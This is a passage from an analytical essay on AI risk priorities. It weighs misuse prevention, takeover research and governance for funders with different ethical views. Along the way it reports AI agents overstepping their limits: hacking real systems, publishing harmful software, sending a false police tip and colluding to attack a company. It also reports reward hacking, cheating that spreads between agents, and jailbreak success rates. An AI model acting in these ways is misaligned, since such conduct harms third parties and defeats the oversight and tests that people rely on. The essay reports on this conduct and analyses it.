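These arguments work better against Ruth than against Omar. Omar doesn't multiply the risk by the number of future people, and a risk of several per cent to everyone alive is not tiny. Guesswork is also harder to avoid than Loi and colleagues suggest, since estimating how many suicides chatbots cause requires it too. They admit that their point about neglected causal chains needs more research.

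The claim that catastrophic risk places no burden on companies is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both since delayed work on their most capable models for safety reasons.

### What if the catastrophe is near?

Bristow and colleagues point out that "long term" is probably the wrong name for the danger of losing control of AI, because losing control could do serious harm within a decade. "Near term" is no better as a name for discrimination, which will last a long time.

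If a takeover came in 2030, nearly all of its victims would be people alive today, including those whom chatbots and biased software are hurting now. The median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by then if progress is rapid. Such a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so a 1% chance means at least 8.3 million expected deaths. If the experts exaggerate the risk a hundredfold, the expected toll is still 83,000. Joan can't dismiss these deaths as belonging to the distant future, though she can reply that they are uncertain and that her money might do nothing to prevent them.

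Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the usual contrast between near-term and long-term concerns combines four questions: whether to study today's AI or far more advanced systems, whether to look at immediate or lasting effects, how much uncertainty to accept, and whether to focus on extreme outcomes. An answer to one question doesn't always predict the answers to the others.

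| | AI involved | Effects | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reinforces a delusion | Today's | Immediate | Documented cases, unknown total | One person |
| Hiring software entrenches inequality | Today's | Over decades | Plausible | Whole groups |
| AI takes control in 2030 | More advanced | Soon and permanent | Disputed | Everyone |

Hiring software is the kind of case Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect, because it uses present technology but might cause injustice that is very hard to undo. Ruth could care about it as much as Joan does.

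They also separate ethical reasons for a priority from factual ones. Some people may focus on present harms because we owe more to people alive today, or because the worst off should come first. Others may do so because advanced AI seems far away or work on it seems futile. The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave a factual reason when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Faster AI progress should change the mind of anyone who thinks as Ng did, but it gives no reason to abandon the belief that the worst off should come first.

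People who confuse these reasons end up answering arguments the other side isn't making. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

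### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The worry is that headlines about extinction make people less concerned about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

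Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

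Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. All groups in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

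One result does support the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop.

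Talking about near-term harms may even be a better way to interest people in AI risk than talking about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, but that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim is untrue. The experiments show only that five headlines don't make ordinary people care less about present harms a few minutes later. Loi and colleagues also worry about money and political influence, and they cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. To find out whether such grants took money away from work on discrimination or deepfakes, someone would have to compare what funders gave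 to each area before and after they became interested in extinction risk.

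## Does misuse prevention or takeover research rank higher, and on which views?

Whether a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe should prioritize misuse prevention or takeover-risk research depends on when the harm would occur, how many people alive now would die, whether humanity would recover, whether the same work also prevents smaller harms, and how much the next dollar would lower the risk.

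The table shows how many lives a project saves in expectation if it lowers the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000. Ruth's column assumes a future of 100 trillion lives. The chances of recovery are made up, and so is the assumption that a future run by AIs would be half as good as one run by humans.

| Disaster | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic kills 1% of people; 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity never recovers | 8,300 | 10 million |
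| Pandemic kills half; 1 in 100 chance that humanity never recovers | 415,000 | 100 million |
| Pandemic kills everyone | 830,000 | 10 billion |
| AI takeover kills half | 415,000 | 5 billion |
| AI takeover kills nobody | 0 | 5 billion |

Omar cares equally about preventing a pandemic and preventing an AI takeover if each would kill half of humanity. Ruth thinks preventing the takeover is worth 50 times as much, because survivors of a pandemic would very probably rebuild, while survivors of a takeover probably couldn't regain control. She would rank misuse prevention first only if it stopped pathogens that could kill nearly everyone, or if it reduced risk far more per dollar than takeover research.

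Timing slightly favours misuse prevention. Criminals can misuse today's systems, whereas a takeover would probably need more capable ones. If a misuse catastrophe would come in two years and a takeover in ten, preventing the misuse catastrophe is worth 1.3 times as much as preventing the takeover at a 3.5% discount rate, and 1.7 times as much at 7%, other things being equal. Omar doesn't discount, but his count of remaining life-years also gives a factor of 1.3.

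### How people try to prevent misuse

AI companies' first defence against misuse is to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, measures how often an attacker gets past these safeguards in a single attempt. For requests about biological weapons, the rate is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries with Astra and 11 with Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban someone who keeps trying. An attacker who succeeded once would also still be far from having a working weapon.

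Safeguards can also fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case. The company wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors. It had a model search the affected conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is mildly reassuring about contractors, but it is little evidence of how often members of the public attempt misuse.

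None of this helps much against someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, concludes that refusals can only "buy time", because freely available models keep getting better. Governments and companies should use that time to build defences that work no matter which model an attacker uses.

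Screening DNA orders is one way to prevent misuse. Someone who has learned how to make a virus still needs physical material. Companies that sell DNA made to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The main weakness is that an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Defences against cyberattacks are more familiar. They include installing updates, setting systems up correctly, protecting passwords and keys, and watching for intruders. According to the essay, software makers have little reason to fix flaws that cost them nothing until someone exploits them, and hospitals and city halls often can't afford full-time security staff. AI could do much of this tedious work for them.

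### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

The evidence of actual misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the country might soon see an unprecedented rise in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

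Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. By 1 December the NCSC was warning, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in the leading models had changed the risks for every organisation.

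The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A funder who pays for cyber defence is therefore mostly helping organisations adopt known protections. Joan should like this, because the victims exist now and the funder can check whether attacks fall.

David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The Windows on Theory essay predicts that defenders will gain more in the end, as AI makes flaws easier to find and repair. If both are right, money for cyber defence does the most good in the next few years.

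Cyber defence does poorly on Omar's count of life-years, because most attacks cause financial losses rather than deaths. At $7 million a life, the low official US figure, preventing all $16.6 billion of the internet-crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 would be worth about 2,400 lives. Health charities save about 220,000 people with $1 billion. An attack that shut down hospitals or power stations for weeks could change this comparison, but none of the attacks in the NCSC's warnings came close to that.

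### How serious is the biological risk?

Biological attacks could kill far more people, but there is much less evidence about them because they are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from past cases. The Windows on Theory essay considers biological weapons the kind of mass-casualty weapon for which lack of knowledge is the biggest obstacle, since many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. That makes an AI adviser more dangerous for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. The essay is also less confident that defenders will have the advantage than it is for cyberattacks.

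Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two models of the risk from engineered diseases differ by a factor of about 300, and estimates of the cost of reducing it differ by a factor of about 100. On the 2022 calculation, spending $1 billion against engineered pandemics saves about a million of the people Omar counts, but only 10,000 on the more cautious published estimate behind it.

Some biological defences also work against natural diseases, and this benefit can be worth more than preventing a catastrophe. Suppose natural pandemics kill 200,000 people a year on average, and spending $1 billion on early detection and faster vaccines lowers this by 1% for ten years, saving 20,000 people. For Omar, these lives add just 2% to the value of the work under the optimistic cost estimate, but make up two-thirds of it under the pessimistic one. Such spending is therefore a safer choice for Omar and Joan than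 the wide range of estimates suggests. The extra lives add little value for Ruth, because humanity recovers from natural pandemics anyway.

Safeguards on AI models don't have this advantage, since a filter that blocks questions about weapons does nothing against influenza.

### What takeover-risk research does

*AI Safety Interventions* lists many varied projects in the field. Alignment research tries to give models the goals their developers intend. In the most common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers against written rules, which reduces the need for human raters. For answers too difficult for a person to check alone, researchers have proposed having two models argue opposite sides while a human judges.

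Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity. One technique breaks this activity up into features that correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If this became reliable enough, they could look for a dangerous goal directly, before the model acts on it.

Evaluations put a model in situations where it could gain from misbehaving and measure how often it does. For example, they can test whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal during a long task, or behaves well only when it seems to be in training.

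Like vaccines, takeover research can also prevent harms smaller than the catastrophe it targets. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from people whose AI agents misbehaved. About 79% of the incidents did negligible or minor damage, 17% did real damage, and 3% did severe or irreversible damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and people post the cases they find striking, so the percentages don't describe AI agents in general. But a method that stops agents from deleting the wrong files helps users today, whether or not it would also help prevent a takeover.

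### How AI systems misbehaved in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 did more than annoy users. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or access restriction, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case, a model that was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

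Four earlier incidents were more serious. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 systems installed. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable. In a reconstruction of the task, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious.

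Agents can also misbehave in groups. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had contacted one another, and that 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to fool the program that scored their test.

A similar kind of cheating, usually called reward hacking, occurs in ordinary tests. In Gray Swan's results, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds a figure of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test covers 25 scenarios. In one, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The large gap between models suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce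 cheating, though a low score may partly mean that a model is better at recognising tests.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so it also affects forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive.

Cheating can spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. The agents then worked on a new problem without seeing teammates' work. Among those that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.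 In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A single agent's safety is therefore a poor guide to how safe a thousand agents will be when they work together.

### Does cheating lead to takeover?

These systems ignored limits and sometimes did harm to finish a task, but nobody has shown that they wanted power for its own sake. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. The Windows on Theory essay calls this "bounded misalignment". A model may solve the wrong version of a problem or break rules to solve the right one, but it doesn't pretend to work on the problem while pursuing something else. Anthropic rates the overall risk of serious harm from its models acting against their intended values as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

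The main factual dispute is whether more capable systems will go further. The usual argument that they will is that power is useful for almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about people, that they will permanently disempower humanity to get it.

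Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. Their best-known theorem relies on counting the goals an agent might have. Suppose an agent can be shut down or end up in one of nine other states, and we assign values to these ten outcomes at random. Shutdown will be the best outcome only a tenth of the time, so "most" goals favour staying on. Thorstad objects that nobody trains an AI by assigning values at random. Someone who meets an old woman at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, and has only one way to help her across, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one.

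This is a good objection to the theorem, but Thorstad's more general case for optimism is weaker. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the worst misreadings of their instructions. When he asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. The 2026 incidents show that sensible answers don't guarantee sensible behaviour. Anthropic reports that one of its models, Claude Fable 5, made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after describing price-fixing as unethical. Such recklessness could become very dangerous in a system that runs power grids or trains its successors, even if the system has no goal of ruling people.

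The argument for takeover risk also has many steps. The version Thorstad discusses has six: people must be able to build powerful agents, they must have strong reasons to do so, aligning the agents must be difficult, some agents must seek power, they must succeed in disempowering humanity, and the result must be a catastrophe. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all six is 26%. At 60% each, it is 5%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

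### How many people would a takeover kill?

For Omar, the value of preventing a takeover is proportional to the share of people it would kill. Ryan Greenblatt's rough guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* are about a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover and an expected death toll of about half the people alive at the time.

The AIs might build so many factories and power plants that Earth became uninhabitable. Keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, so Greenblatt, like MacAskill, thinks even a slight wish to spare us might be enough to save us. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have such a wish, either for its own sake or because someone else rewards them for sparing us, and a 20% chance that, if they do, it isn't enough. After some adjustments, he estimates that industrial expansion kills about 30% of people in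 expectation.

AIs might also want to harm people because of something they picked up in training, though he thinks this is unlikely. Or they might kill many people to win or keep control. He guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the struggle for power would kill a quarter of humanity on average. Weaker AIs would probably kill more, because they couldn't be sure of winning otherwise.

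A reader who shares much of Greenblatt's reasoning sees at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about us even a little, which implies that nearly everyone would die. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* is closer to Greenblatt's view and thinks a takeover is more like 50% than 99% likely to kill billions.

Greenblatt thinks such disagreements shouldn't change most people's actions much. That is true for Ruth, who loses most of the future either way, but the disagreements matter a great deal for Omar. The table adjusts the earlier estimates, which assumed that nobody survives.

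| Share of living people who die | Cut in takeover risk that $1 billion needs to match health charities | Cost per life-year, 2022 calculation | Cost per life-year, experts' risk with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2,000 | $111 | $1,800 |
| 25% | 1 in 5,000 | $44 | $720 |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | $22 | $360 |
| 90% | 1 in 18,000 | $12 | $200 |

Health charities save a life-year for $58 to $92. On the 2022 calculation, takeover research is more cost-effective than all of them if a takeover would kill at least 20% of people, and less cost-effective than all of them if it would kill fewer than 12%. On the experts' figures, it is less cost-effective than the charities in every row.

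Counting only life-years leaves out some of what Omar would lose. A takeover that killed nobody could still take away people's freedom, and Greenblatt warns that some survivors might face something as bad as death.

If AIs might start a pandemic to win control, vaccines and protective equipment would save lives even if the takeover succeeded. This gives Omar a second reason to fund them. That reason is weak for Ruth, because saving people during a successful takeover doesn't give them back control of the future.

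### What would the next dollar do?

Both fields have other sources of money. Companies want to sell agents that don't cheat their customers, so they will pay for some alignment research even without donors. They also control the models that researchers need. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave it access, and it used about $400,000 in free credits to run the companies' models. Since the field lacks talent more than money, a donor may do more good by training people or paying for research that companies have no reason to fund, such as work on dangers that won't affect the next product.

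Governments and businesses already pay for much of the world's defence against pandemics and cyberattacks. The gaps are where those who could prevent the harm wouldn't suffer from it, as with DNA suppliers that don't screen orders or software that nobody maintains.

Crowding can also change the ranking. Suppose again that each doubling of total spending on a field removes the same share of its risk. Suppose also that there is a 10% risk of a takeover that kills half of humanity and a 3% risk of a pandemic that kills everyone. Omar should then prefer takeover research until total spending on it is 1.7 times that on pandemic prevention.

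Either kind of work could also backfire. The NCSC notes that attackers are using software that security experts designed to test defences. Anthropic's four serious incidents all happened during security evaluations, for which the company had switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Projects that give attackers nothing new, such as vaccines or DNA screening, suit a funder who is especially anxious not to do harm.

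The most common worry about takeover research is that it speeds up AI. A model that follows instructions better is more useful, so it brings in more money to build the next one. By the 2022 calculation, $1 billion of safety work lowers a 10% risk of takeover by one in 3,000, or about 0.03 percentage points. If that risk would otherwise fall by 10% a year as other research continues, bringing dangerous AI forward by 12 days cancels the benefit. If half of humanity would die in a takeover, the extra risk from those 12 days amounts to about 1.4 million expected deaths. But if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, getting it 12 days sooner saves almost 2 million lives. Omar might therefore think the earlier arrival is good, though Ruth would consider it a terrible trade.

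Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, use a climbing analogy to raise a different problem. Safety equipment lets a climber get higher, so if a fall is inevitable, it will be from a greater height. Safety measures may likewise keep AI in use until it is powerful enough for its failure to be catastrophic. The argument depends on failure being inevitable. If research can make a fatal failure avoidable, or give people time to respond to smaller failures, the safety measures are worth having.

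### Which disagreements are about facts?

The 2022 calculation assumes that $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk of takeover and that $2.4 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk of a pandemic that kills everyone. If a takeover kills half of humanity and an AI-run future is half as good as a human-run one, takeover research does a third more good per dollar than pandemic prevention on both Omar's view and Ruth's. The next table shows how far each assumption must change, with the others fixed, before pandemic prevention comes first.

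| Assumption | Omar switches | Ruth switches |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of takeover is 10% | Below 7.5% | Below 7.5% |
| Half of living people die in a takeover | Below 37.5% | Never |
| AI-run future is 50% as good | Never | Above 62.5% |
| Removing 1% of takeover risk costs $3 billion | Above $4 billion | Above $4 billion |

The first, second and fourth rows are about facts, and all the limits are well within the range of expert disagreement. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, although their definition of catastrophe isn't limited to takeovers. Someone who expects slow progress could rank pandemics first on either view. The third row involves both a factual question about what AIs would do and an ethical question about what makes a future good.

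Ethical views matter more if the pandemic wouldn't kill everyone. Suppose it would kill half of humanity and leave only a 1 in 100 chance that the survivors never recover, with the risk of a pandemic still 3% and the cost unchanged. Takeover research is then 2.7 times as good as pandemic prevention for Omar and 133 times as good for Ruth. If Thorstad's doubts led them both to lower their estimates of takeover risk from 10% to 1%, Omar would switch to pandemic prevention, while Ruth would still think takeover research was 13 times as good.

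## Does governance rank high under every view?

Governance can lower the risk of both an AI takeover and an engineered pandemic, because one law can make every AI company in a country take precautions that a donor would otherwise have to fund project by project. But governance measures vary widely, from reporting requirements to a worldwide ban.

| Measure | Harms it touches | How soon it works | How it could backfire |
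|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and transparency | Almost any, including present harms | Months | Companies stop looking for problems they would have to report |
| Outside testing | Mainly misuse and takeover | Months | Lax testers give false reassurance |
| Whistleblower protection | Anything a company hides | When someone comes forward | Security secrets leak |
| Liability | Harms whose victims can sue | Years, or sooner if companies fear lawsuits | Companies avoid keeping records of risks |
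| Licensing | Misuse and takeover | A year or more | Small companies can't compete, and officials gain power |
| Chip controls | Misuse and takeover, by slowing rivals | Months to years | Rivals smuggle chips or build their own |
| International agreements | Races between countries | Years | Countries sign and then cheat |
| Bans | Mainly takeover | At once, if everyone obeys | Benefits come later, and work moves abroad or underground |

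### What the law already requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, finds that these laws centre on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for handling severe risks. The governor of Illinois signed its law on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It adds a stronger check, a yearly independent audit of safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

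The European Union has gone further by allowing its Commission, since 2 August 2026, to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Makers of the most advanced models must deal with risks from cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control, and with threats to fundamental rights.

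Joan gets more from the European rules than from the American ones. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI and deepfakes must carry labels. But the EU has postponed its rules for many high-risk systems, including hiring software, until December 2027.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has just begun. Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

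### Why people who disagree can both want information

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the EU found out from a company blog post. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained about this publicly, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A regulator that learns of an incident only when a company chooses to publish it can't do much to prevent the next one.

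Information is useful even to people who want opposite policies. Suppose the next generation of AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. The table gives made-up scores for a pause, in each adviser's own units, where carrying on scores zero.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, if AI is very dangerous | +10 | +4 |
| Pause, if AI is fairly safe | −1 | −8 |
| Average for always pausing | +4.5 | −2 |
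| Average for pausing only if a reliable test finds danger | +5 | +2 |

Without the test, Ruth would pause and Omar wouldn't. With it, both would pause only if the danger is real. Omar gains two units from the test, while Ruth gains only half a unit because she would have paused anyway.

The test is useful only if someone would act on its result and it can tell the two cases apart. A comment on *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* gives the example of an inspector who watches a robot put strawberries on plates and can't tell how powerful the same system would be if it had an unlimited goal. Publishing results can also do harm. Details of a weakness help attackers, and news of a breakthrough may make competitors hurry, so some reports should go to a regulator first.

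Whistleblower protection is cheap and doesn't depend on a test to reveal a problem. An employee may know that managers ignored a warning, or that someone secretly trained a model to obey one executive. Ruth, Omar and Joan would all want to know about either. The EU now has a confidential reporting channel for people who work with model makers.

The American laws could be more useful to Joan. California's law concentrates on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that contributes to suicides one at a time and software that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants both fall well short of that threshold. Extending the reporting duty to such cases would cost companies money, but it would also provide counts of present harms, which nobody has now.

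### Who does the testing?

Some testers now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

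Embedded evaluators can see internal models and records that an outside tester would miss. But these arrangements are voluntary. A company chooses its evaluators and could decline to renew an agreement after a damaging report, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient.

A law could remove that choice. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Congress moves slowly, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

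In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe.

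Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes two main criticisms of the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they would probably compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. The draft would also require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but it doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does prefer the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

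Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. An earlier bipartisan draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One national standard is easier to follow than fifty, but a weak one that blocks stronger state laws could leave people less safe than no national law. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators later, so only Congress could correct a mistake.

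Licensing the evaluators would deal with the race to the cheapest audit, and it gives officials much less power than licensing the models themselves.

Liability helps Joan more than Ruth. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company fix a chatbot, but it loses force when the damages exceed everything the company owns. At $7 million a life, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for about 140,000 deaths, so its owners would lose no more from a disaster that killed 100 million people than from one that killed 140,000. Companies also resist liability rules before they become law. California's AI safety law lost some of its liability provisions before it passed (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

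### Bans and emergency powers

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban.

The bill covers some existing systems as well as future ones. It prohibits any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate such research. A ban this broad might take away tools that people already use for medicine and cyber defence.

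The value of a ban depends heavily on whether other countries join. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a ban in only one country raises this to 22% because less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. If every country joins, the risk falls, but superintelligence comes five years later. For Omar, that delay could mean about 310 million more deaths, or 3.7% of the people now alive, if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented nearly all deaths. The table shows how likely worldwide participation must be for the ban to do more good than harm.

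| Fall in risk if every country joins | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 17% | 24% |
| 5 percentage points | 29% | 61% |
| 3 percentage points | 40% | Never worthwhile |

Ruth and Omar nearly agree about a worldwide ban if it would make AI much safer, and the argument is then about diplomacy. If it would make AI only slightly safer, they disagree because of their ethical views. Joan might support a ban that stopped products that hurt people, but not one that only stopped systems that don't exist yet.

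Bans and other strong controls also need a strong enforcer. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of the House proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). An official with that power could stop an escaping model within hours, whereas the court case in Anthropic's draft might take too long. But the same official could shut down a company for political reasons, or threaten to do so until it cooperates.

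That worry has a recent precedent. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Hashim thinks this experience explains why Anthropic's draft makes it so hard for the government to block a model.

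One compromise would let an agency stop a model for two weeks but require a court's approval for a longer stop. Omar would lose little from a mistaken two-week stop, and Ruth would get a fast response without giving officials permanent control. The court would protect people only if the government obeyed it.

### Chips and international agreements

Chip controls can slow AI development in one country without a treaty. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. If such controls widen the American lead, American companies have more time for safety work before a competitor catches up. The controls also concentrate power in one country and may make China less willing to sign any agreement.

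Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate an agreement it calls the Manchester Compact. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that this effort needs both the US and China to take part.

The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
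- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
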